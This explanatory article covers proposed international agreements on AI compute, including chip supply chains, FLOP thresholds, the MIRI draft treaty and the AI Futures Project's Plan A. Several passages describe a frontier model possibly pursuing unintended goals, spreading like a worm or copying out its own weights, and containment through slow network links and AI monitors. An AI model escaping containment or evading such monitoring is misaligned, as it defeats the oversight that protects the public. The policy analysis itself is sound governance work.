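# International agreements on AI compute and graded levels of containment for frontier AI

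## What a compute agreement would regulate, and why compute

A compute compact is an agreement, legally binding or political, under which states would limit, license or monitor the computing power used for the most capable AI systems. In the field, "compute" means both the computation needed to train or run a system and the hardware that performs it. No binding international limit on AI compute exists, though research groups have drafted some. A few governments have domestic rules for very large training runs, and the United States has controlled exports of advanced chips to China since 2022.

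A related proposal, also not law, would apply once a powerful system exists. It would set graded requirements for how securely the owner must contain the system and how strong the evidence of containment must be, so that one government can rely on another's assurances.

### How developers make and run a frontier model

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced models. Such a model is a neural network, which is essentially a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers.

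Most of the work goes into setting those numbers. In pre-training, the network processes vast amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and predicts each next word. A program measures how far off each prediction was and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this on new text for weeks or months. The resulting numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model.

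Post-training then turns the text predictor into a usable assistant or agent. The developer trains the network further on chosen examples, or rewards it for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that this stage typically took much less compute than pre-training.

Inference means running the finished model. One copy needs perhaps a few dozen AI accelerators, the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI, but a popular product runs so many copies that the total is large. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments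 rather than final training runs.

Existing rules mostly aim at the final training run, but inference can also add capability. A model does better with the same weights when it makes many attempts at a problem or reasons longer before it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the compute this takes is sometimes comparable to that of a small training run. An agreement that covered only training would leave out any capability a state gained later by using more compute to run an existing model.

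### What the units measure

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal points. FLOP measures the total work in a training run, and FLOP/s measures how fast the hardware does it. Dividing the total FLOP by the FLOP/s gives the time the run takes.

The US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used both. It required developers to tell the government about models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and owners to report computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. (The order is no longer law. A later one revoked it in January 2025, as Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).) A cluster exactly at the reporting line would need

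10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds

to finish a run exactly at the notification line, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters do not sustain their rated peak. At 40 per cent of it, the same run would take 29 days.

Counting hardware across countries needs a common unit, since an accelerator from Google and one from Nvidia differ in speed. The usual choice is the H100-equivalent, after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, works it out like this:

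H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many such operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on the chips' specifications, and real performance can differ. It also leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which affect what a cluster can train.

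The same organisation estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates have wide error bars, with DeepMind's running from 1.0 to 2.5 million. One million H100-equivalents would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

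The five labs together come to roughly 6 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million were operating worldwide. So more than half of the world's AI hardware was in use outside the labs that an agreement would mainly concern. An inspectorate would still have to account for that hardware, since someone could gather part of it in one place and train a frontier model there.

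### Why compute and not data, code or people

Regulating compute makes sense only if compute drives AI capability, and the evidence that it does is strong. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years over that time, and the rest of the growth came from developers buying more chips. They kept buying because of scaling laws, which describe how a model's error at predicting text falls smoothly, roughly as a power law, as compute, data and model size grow together. Scaling laws less reliably predict particular skills, which can appear suddenly. Compute is a proxy for capability, and it becomes a less accurate one over time as algorithms improve.

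The case for governing compute is that it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, which sets it apart from the other ingredients of AI. Sastry and colleagues add a fourth property, a concentrated supply chain, and rate each ingredient as follows.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
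| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

*Detectable* means that large-scale AI is hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. OpenAI's total computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes. Sites on that scale need permits, grid connections and cooling equipment, and most of them are visible in satellite images. But the images do not show what the computers inside are doing, and most large data centres hold ordinary hardware. A determined state could also build underground or inside another industrial plant, at considerably higher cost.

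*Excludable* means that whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them, if necessary by unplugging them. Two users cannot have the same processing time on the same chip. Algorithms are harder to restrict, and the US government failed when it tried to limit access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so a government could cut off a developer by instructing a few of these companies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that a developer could get around this by renting in another jurisdiction.

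Compute is *quantifiable* in the sense that it "can be easily measured, reported, and verified," as Sastry and colleagues put it. This is mostly right for hardware. An inspector can count chips and look up their specifications, which nobody can do for a research team's talent. The FLOP total of a training run is harder to verify, because the developer's own records are normally the only source for it. Ansari found that none of the arrangements in the European Union, the United States and Britain had an independent technical means of checking the compute figures that developers reported. That may be enough between friendly parties, but a treaty between rivals would need a better way to check the figures.

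### The supply chain

A frontier accelerator combines a few components that very few firms can make.

The processor itself, or logic die, needs circuits so fine that manufacturers print them with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes EUV machines. Its customer TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

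High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to the processor and consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. According to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026), the three suppliers' shares of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 were 50 per cent for SK hynix, 33 per cent for Samsung and 18 per cent for Micron (the total exceeds 100 because of rounding). Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports that the investment bank Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix. Bernstein based its estimates on Korean export statistics for the regions where each firm makes or packages its memory. This is relevant to verification because it suggests that outsiders can track the output of a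 critical component from trade data, at least while nobody is trying to hide it.

Memory makers also depend on ASML. SK hynix reportedly plans to buy around $8 billion of EUV equipment from ASML by the end of 2027 (Garg, 2026, *SK Hynix invests in EUV as AI boom tightens conventional DRAM supply*).

The last step is advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* describes CoWoS, the TSMC packaging process that today's leading chips rely on. CoWoS places the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a thin silicon base that connects them. Packaging was the industry's main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025.

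Epoch AI calculated that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, took over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM memory supply, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic production. This may be the most useful finding about the chain for an agreement. Someone counting chips at the logic factories would have to sort through products mostly unrelated to AI accelerators, while nearly everything at the packaging lines and memory makers would be relevant.

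Concentration also means that a few governments, chiefly those of the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, could together track most new accelerators. How long this will last is uncertain. Chinese firms have been working towards their own supply chain, and some analysts think that a manufacturer could make high-end chips without EUV if it accepted a large loss of efficiency. Ansari argues that the window is narrowing, and compares it with the time needed to put treaty-grade monitoring functions into chips, which is 18 months to four years of development and then another four years before enough of the world's chips have them. Control over new production also doesn't cover the chips already sold, which amounted to about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

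### How much, and how securely

A limit on compute determines how much AI a state may build, but an agreement also needs separate rules for how securely the state must hold what it has built.

Even if a state keeps to every limit, a thief could steal the weights of a model it was permitted to train, and would need none of the training compute to use them. A few dozen accelerators can run a copy, and satellites can't pick out so few, which is why the table above lists trained models as having low detectability. The model itself is also a concern. Sastry and colleagues warn that a future model might pursue unintended goals and spread through networks like a computer worm, and that a model used inside its developer's own systems could find it easier to reach private code and data, including its own weights.

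Containment measures keep a model's weights, copies and actions within authorised limits, protecting against both theft and the model's own conduct. Assurance is justified confidence that a requirement is met, based on evidence that others can examine. The two are easy to confuse. If a model's weights filled two terabytes and the only cable out of the building carried one megabit per second, the slow cable would be a simple form of containment. Copying the whole model out through it would take about six months, whether a hacker or the model itself did the copying.

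A foreign government that has only the operator's word for how much data the cable can carry has no assurance, even if the operator is telling the truth. It gains some assurance if its inspectors measure the link, look for other ways data could leave, seal them, and return later to check the seals. Inspectors can also gain assurance that containment is weak. For example, if they confirm that the cable carries ten gigabits per second, they know that someone could copy the weights out in under half an hour.

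A seal on a port shows afterwards that someone opened it, but does not prevent them from doing so. Ansari argues that hardware used to police an AI treaty should meet the same standard, providing evidence of tampering, as in the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, rather than an absolute barrier to it. Model weights also need a strong barrier, because a broken seal may prove a theft but will not bring the copy back.

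A containment assurance level would be a single grade for how strong both the containment and the evidence for it must be.

### What existing treaty law contains

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, adopted in May 2024 by the Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, neither limits compute nor mentions it. Its 36 articles oblige parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 16 comes closest to a prohibition. It requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on certain *uses* of AI.

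Much of what a compute agreement would cover lies outside the convention. Article 3 leaves out national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Frontier training runs fall into that last category almost by definition. Each party handles oversight domestically and reports to a conference of the parties, and no party inspects another's data centres.

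The convention is not yet in force either. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China. It listed only one ratification, by the European Union, which is not a member of the Council.

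The text covers containment in even less detail. Article 12 requires parties to promote the reliability of AI systems, as appropriate, through measures that "could include" requirements for adequate security. It sets no grades and requires no evidence, and no other instrument has an international scale of containment assurance in force.

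## What the draft agreements would require of states

The detailed rules for a compute agreement exist only in drafts by researchers and campaign groups. Most are meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, before people know how to control it. The drafts differ on how much AI development should continue in the meantime. Some would stop it near its 2025 level, some would set a higher ceiling, and others would allow large projects under licence.

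Two drafts, both from non-profits, are much more detailed than the rest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty that would halt AI progress for as long as necessary. The AI Futures Project's draft would let development continue under joint US-Chinese supervision, then pause it when AI matches the most gifted humans.

### The MIRI agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles with commentary and precedents from earlier treaties. They think developers are not on track to solve alignment (making an AI reliably pursue the goals people intend) before someone builds superintelligence.

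Article I forbids each party from developing or deploying superintelligence, or permitting activities that materially advance towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not test for that, so another clause presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. In practice, the obligations concern chips, training runs and research.

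The United States and China would run the agreement. They are the only initial members of its Executive Council, which acts by consensus, and each can veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that does the daily work. The Council can invite other states to its discussions or admit them as members. States outside the Council have no vote, even on amendments, which take effect as soon as the Council agrees. This asks a lot of states such as India or France, but Scher and colleagues defend it as an accurate reflection of who matters in AI and a way to keep decisions fast.

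Each party would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, list its chips and put it in a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely. Governments would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction.

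A plant that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the Council could cap annual output to keep states from stockpiling chips for a sudden race. Parties could normally sell AI chips to each other, but selling the machines that make them would require the consent of the whole Council, because a state that bought the machines could leave the agreement and go on making chips for years. Parties normally couldn't sell either chips or machines to non-members.

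For training, the draft has three bands:

- Above a strict threshold of 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, it bans training altogether.
- Between that and a monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP, a developer needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. It must hand over its code, give supervised access to its data and use only techniques from an approved list.
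- Below the monitored threshold, it needs no permission.

The technical body could exempt activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, in some cases even above the strict threshold.

The agreement would treat existing models leniently. Between 50 and 100 models had passed the strict threshold by mid-2025, and many had public weights that governments could not recall. People could keep using these models, but a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would restrict further training. This leniency rests on Scher and colleagues' judgement that the models of August 2025 were not obviously able to do much to advance superintelligence just by running. If a model could do that, they write, states would have to police inference as well as training, with more invasive checks. Models have improved considerably since then, so a government taking up the text now would first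 have to revisit that judgement.

Limits on training would not be enough if developers kept finding ways to reach the same capabilities with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 16 H100s today would need only two in two years. Article VIII of the draft therefore also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading a training run across many small clusters, and better AI chips. States could not fund, host, teach or publish the prohibited part of this work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal.

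To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, follow where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier work. These numbers are small enough to make tracking plausible. But they concede that a few people using ordinary computers to work on a quite different approach to AI might escape notice. The research ban looks like both the weakest part of the draft and the most intrusive for individuals.

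### How the halt would end

The agreement has no expiry date, but Scher and colleagues' commentary suggests conditions that might justify lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in their field, and experts would have to agree that the methods work for superintelligence. The world would also need strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

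The articles contain none of these conditions. Relaxing the limits would require only the consent of every Council member, so either the United States or China could prolong the halt alone.

A state could leave the agreement on 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to give up or disable its covered clusters and chip-making equipment, and afterwards it would still face sanctions or, as a last resort, military action if it tried to build superintelligence. The authors acknowledge that these exit terms go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. A government that left to join a race would have little reason to comply, and they cite North Korea's departure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a warning. They mention stronger options, such as letting the United States and China each hold a switch that permanently shuts off the other's clusters, or having both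 put key infrastructure in third countries, where others could seize or destroy it.

States that never joined would lose access to new chips. In a follow-up post, MIRI's team adds that members should ban imports of AI services developed in those states and let any state that joins use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial applications.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign all this at once. One path they sketch begins with a joint US-Chinese declaration and some sharing of information. It then adds confidential disclosure of high-consequence systems and advance notice of large training runs, followed by trials of verification. The bans would take effect only after these steps.

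### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario and contains no treaty text. It describes year by year what AI Futures Project would like governments to do, which it calls Plan A. In the scenario, governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Without American and Chinese action, it would have arrived in 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan is based on the idea that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough for the world to get ready. AI Futures Project assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, and has everyone else, including China, behave as it thinks they really would.

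The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the central deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. First, the two governments take joint control of new chips by telling the few designers and factories to supply only licensed customers. They then find existing chips and move them to licensed data centres, where each side can send auditors and install monitoring equipment. Alexander thinks this equipment would take one or two years to prepare. New training stops worldwide while the two sides negotiate the rest of the deal.

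The AI Futures Project reportedly expects the two governments to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The estimate comes from the project's own modelling of secret AI programmes, and nobody has attempted such a search. *Additional research for Plan A*, a list of open questions from the scenario's team, describes "substantial uncertainty" about the modelling and differing intuitions within the team.

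Even if the estimate is right, about 300,000 H100-equivalents would be unaccounted for, or 1.5 per cent of the 20 million or so sold by the end of 2025. MIRI's draft would make states declare any cluster above 16. Astral Codex Ten also applies the percentage to each country, so that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips under audit. That would not follow from a worldwide figure. If China held a tenth of the world's chips and all the missing ones were there, it would be hiding 15 per cent of its stock. The authors calculate that a country training AI on the hidden 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI.

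Training resumes in the early 2030s. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek continue to build and sell models, but only inside the monitored data centres and below a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together. All AI research becomes public, which allows dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the leaders. The weights of frontier models stay secret, because a hidden project or a terrorist could use a public copy. Other countries follow the rules but have little say in them. In exchange, they get access to the AI and a share of the wealth it creates.

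The capability ceiling stops rising in the mid-2030s, when AI is at about the level of top human geniuses. Vast numbers of copies then work on alignment and most other problems. Nobody can be sure these systems are trustworthy, so the plan relies mainly on containment. Operators keep the network links so slow that copying the weights out would take decades, and they search people for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries monitor everything the contained systems do. Alexander accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, which is why the pause comes before one exists.

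Plan A therefore needs containment far more than MIRI's agreement does, because that agreement would prevent anyone from training such models. Alexander allows about ten years for the alignment work, but the scenario reaches superintelligence in 2040, only about five years into the pause. He adds that the world should wait until 2100 if the AIs need that long to be sure, so 2040 is best read as an illustration.

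If the deal collapsed during these years, both countries would have far more hardware than when they signed it. AI Futures Project calls its solution in the scenario "mutually assured compute destruction". China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so that each country's data centres are within reach of the other's forces. If the deal ends, the rival's forces move in on the data centres, and the owner destroys its chips to prevent their capture.

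How the parties would decide what to ban is less clear. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the scenario for offering little more than transparency. Once a training practice is disclosed, it becomes illegal if a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, generally agree that it is unsafe. This leaves the most important decisions to whoever has the most leverage at the time. MIRI's Council gives two states even more power, but it starts with written limits that stay in place until both agree to change them.

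### Plan A or Plan S

The AI Futures Project calls a long shutdown of the kind MIRI wants "Plan S". The project's main argument against it is that deals don't last. Alexander points to the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and to the nuclear deal with Iran, which by his count barely lasted two years. If a halt collapsed after decades without progress, the race would start again.

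In his account, waiting has other drawbacks. It gives any hidden project more time. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once someone can train a dangerous model on a university laboratory's hardware, no agreement can be verified. The world also stays exposed for longer to dangers that AI might help with, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He concludes that a delay should last decades at most.

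*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the scenario's authors, ranks a breakdown of the deal as a bigger risk than covert projects. It also argues that the length of a slowdown matters less than how much relevant safety work people do during it and how much extra cost developers can bear for safety.

Scher and colleagues doubt that AI can do the safety work. The first human-level systems may not be able to solve alignment quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. People would also need good reason to believe that these systems were trying to help, or that they could get useful work out of systems that weren't. MIRI's research ban is meant to slow the spread of dangerous know-how. Plan A would speed it up, since any hidden project could also read the published research.

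The disagreement is about how long a deal would hold and how much useful safety research early AI could do. Plan A says that Plan S would be preferable if a stable deal were likely and training more capable AI early on had little safety benefit. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that Plan A puts the chance of its own agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48 per cent. That is a good reason to doubt that a halt would last several decades, but it is also a serious problem for Plan A, which needs the deal to hold for about ten years. If Plan A failed halfway, the world would have more capable models and better-known methods than after a failed halt, and more chips too unless the two sides had destroyed them. The alignment research done by then would have to be good enough to make up for that.

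### Narrower proposals

In *A Narrow Path*, Miotti, Bilge and colleagues (2024) also propose halting the development of superintelligence for at least twenty years. Governments would first pass national laws to forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems or can break out of their environment, and to license large training runs. They would then set up an international commission and a joint laboratory for the most advanced permitted work.

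*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would cap the compute used to train a model and the rate at which anyone can run one. The cap on running models is unusual, and it would cover some of the capability that developers gain from inference. The proposal is aimed at AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and it would still allow powerful systems that lack one of the three.

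*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" for stopping dangerous training runs. It combines limits built into chips, tracking of chips and their users, and legal measures such as export controls, production caps and licences.

Belfield (2025) proposes four institutions but no general ceiling. States would regulate frontier developers at home, and an International AI Agency would monitor those rules. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only states whose rules the agency had certified could import advanced chips. The fourth institution is a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would train frontier models.

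*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause a project if its risk was unacceptable. Of the smaller proposals, this one comes closest to making permission depend on evidence of containment. In July 2026, the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace suggested that states make only a narrow core of rules binding.

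| Draft | Activity covered | Parties | What stays allowed | Duration | Verifying body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training, AI research, chip production, clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | United States and China first, then all states | Existing models, small runs, approved medium runs, exempt applications | Unlimited | Coalition Technical Body, with US and Chinese inspectors |
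| AI Futures Project | Frontier training and nearly all AI chips | United States and China, others with little say | Training below a shared, rising ceiling until the mid-2030s | To about 2040, longer if necessary | US and Chinese auditors |
| Miotti and colleagues | Superintelligence, self-improving AI, large training runs | National laws first, then an international treaty | Licensed training | At least 20 years | National regulators, then an international commission |
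| Aguirre | Training and inference above caps | National rules, then agreement between states | AI below the caps that does not combine all three traits | No fixed term | National authorities, with controls in chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Dangerously large training runs | States worldwide | Licensed use of compute within limits | No fixed term | Independent verifiers |
| Belfield | Frontier training and chip imports | States with certified rules | Regulated frontier training | No fixed term | International AI Agency |
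| Scholefield and colleagues | Development above a compute threshold | Treaty members | Development that passes audits | No fixed term | Network of AI safety institutes |

### Halting, capping or licensing

Under a halt, a company that wants to train a model more capable than any today has to wait until the parties change the rules. Under a cap, only the size of the training run determines whether it is allowed. Under a licence, an authority examines the project and its safeguards and may approve it.

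Scher and colleagues favour a halt because nobody can confidently predict an AI's capabilities before training it. They would rather limit capability directly, but use compute as the available proxy. If the limit is too low, the world loses some useful AI for a while, but if it is too high, the mistake may be permanent. They also think a halt is easier to verify, since inspectors can more easily tell whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. They object to licensing because regulators do not know how to align advanced AI either, and so could not tell which projects to approve.

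A cap lets states settle on a number once rather than argue over a judgement in every case. Arms control agreements have used such limits before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits that required the great powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The effect of a cap depends heavily on the number chosen. Aguirre's training cap is a thousand times MIRI's strict threshold and was above the largest known training runs when he proposed it. It would have slowed the next generation of models, whereas MIRI's would have stopped work that many companies were already doing.

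Licensing keeps more of the benefits of AI than a cap on size, and it resembles how governments already regulate medicines and aircraft. It can also reward developers for better safeguards, which a cap cannot. Its weakness is that the licensing authority would face pressure to approve domestic companies, particularly if refusing one means falling behind a rival. An international licence would also need a shared standard of proof. If Chinese and American officials cannot agree on what evidence shows that a data centre is secure, each will suspect the other of approving its own companies too easily.

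The two main drafts mix all three approaches. MIRI's draft bans the largest training runs and requires a licence for medium ones. Plan A starts with a halt, moves to a rising cap and then halts again.

### What a halt would cost

The most obvious objection to a halt is that it would deny people the benefits of better AI. Alexander hopes for a cure for cancer by 2035 and double- or even triple-digit economic growth under Plan A. These are optimistic guesses, but if he is even partly right, a halt of several decades would lead to many deaths that better AI could have prevented.

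Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up beneficial capabilities, but argue that people could keep using today's models and developing specialised ones, and that the danger outweighs the benefits still lost. Many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

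This is a strong argument for slowing down but a weaker one for halting for decades. The authors think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They don't estimate how much each further year would reduce the risk or what its downsides would be.

A halt would also concentrate power. Two governments would control the rules for the world's AI hardware, and officials everywhere would know who owned chips and where AI researchers worked. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could misuse this power, but they argue that the present course is worse because a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers and multilateral control, and note that other industries already accept intrusive supervision. The US Nuclear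 Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

The comparison with an unregulated race is persuasive for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. It is less persuasive as an argument against licensing, which would also restrain the race without requiring governments to track individual researchers.

Plan A has met a similar complaint. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander reports that several critics called its chip tracking an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". He rejects the description, and he has a good case as far as chips are concerned, because the controls would mainly affect a few designers, factories and very large data centres, and would tighten restrictions that partly exist already. MIRI's research ban is harder to defend this way because it requires governments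 to watch people as well as machines.

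## How compute thresholds are set and why they age

Most of the draft agreements that give numbers set their main threshold as a total number of operations. To apply it, a developer or an inspector has to estimate how many operations a training run takes, and there are two standard ways to do that.

### Estimating the size of a run

The first method starts from the model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

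Parameters are the network's adjustable numbers. Tokens are the pieces of text it reads, usually a short word or part of a longer one. Passing one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about

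6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This estimate works for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the estimate for them should count only that fraction.

The second method starts from the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips sustain. An inspector can use this formula without seeing the model, then compare the result with the compute needed to train the declared model. If the declared model accounts for only half of what the chips could have done, either the chips ran inefficiently or they also did other work.

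MIRI's draft is a good test case because it lets people keep up to 16 H100s without declaring them. Scher and colleagues rate an H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 16 of them perform about 1.58 × 10^16. To reach the draft's monitored threshold, they would need

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds

or about a week at peak speed. At 40 per cent utilisation it would take about 18 days. The same chips would need six months to reach the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model, and five years to reach the strict threshold of 10^24.

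Scher and colleagues chose the cluster limit to make large illegal runs "infeasibly slow" on undeclared hardware. The limit achieves this for the strict threshold, but it does much less to protect the two lower thresholds, because the owner of an undeclared cluster could pass either of them within a year.

These times assume 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast, so a developer who trained in 8-bit could finish in about half the time. But the draft requires developers to report the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so they can't lower their reported totals by using less precise arithmetic.

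### The proposed limits

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, collected the thresholds from eight proposals and found numbers in four of them.

| | MIRI | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Ban on further training of existing models above | 10^23 FLOP | – | – | – |
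| Monitoring or licensing of training above | 10^22 FLOP | – | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Ban on processing speed above | – | – | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Monitoring or licensing of processing speed above | 16 H100s (1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s) | – | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

Miotti and colleagues would also require a licence for modifications that make an existing model more capable, whatever the compute.

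A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would reach MIRI's strict threshold in about seven hours and the 10^27 FLOP limit in almost ten months. Under Miotti and colleagues' plan, a developer who stayed at 10^19 FLOP/s, about the peak speed of 10,000 H100s, would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so the speed limit would usually constrain developers before the limit on total compute did. Aguirre's 10^20 FLOP/s limit applies to running a model rather than training it.

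None of these numbers comes from a measurement of where danger begins. Scher and colleagues describe many of the numbers in their draft as guesses that need further study. They also suggest the final numbers might go outside the main text, as with nuclear safeguards, where each country settled inspection details with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

A limit of 10^24 FLOP is very low by current standards. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Anyone can download both models, but under the draft nobody could train an equivalent model from scratch in the same way.

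### The European threshold

The European Union's AI Act, which is law, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risks. The developer may still train and sell the model, but has to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Under the timetable the EU adopted in 2024, these duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission could fine developers from August 2026.

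The threshold was still 10^25 when Ansari reviewed the law in April 2026. Article 51(3) allows updates but gives no formula or schedule for them. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. The EU's threshold is meant to pick out the leading models for extra scrutiny. It has to rise because if the compute in leading training runs doubles every six months, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, and a fixed threshold soon catches models well behind the frontier. MIRI's threshold is meant to prevent a level of capability, and it has to fall because developers need less compute to reach that level every year. A government that borrowed the EU's 10^25 for a treaty would have to decide which purpose the threshold should serve.

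### What counts as one run

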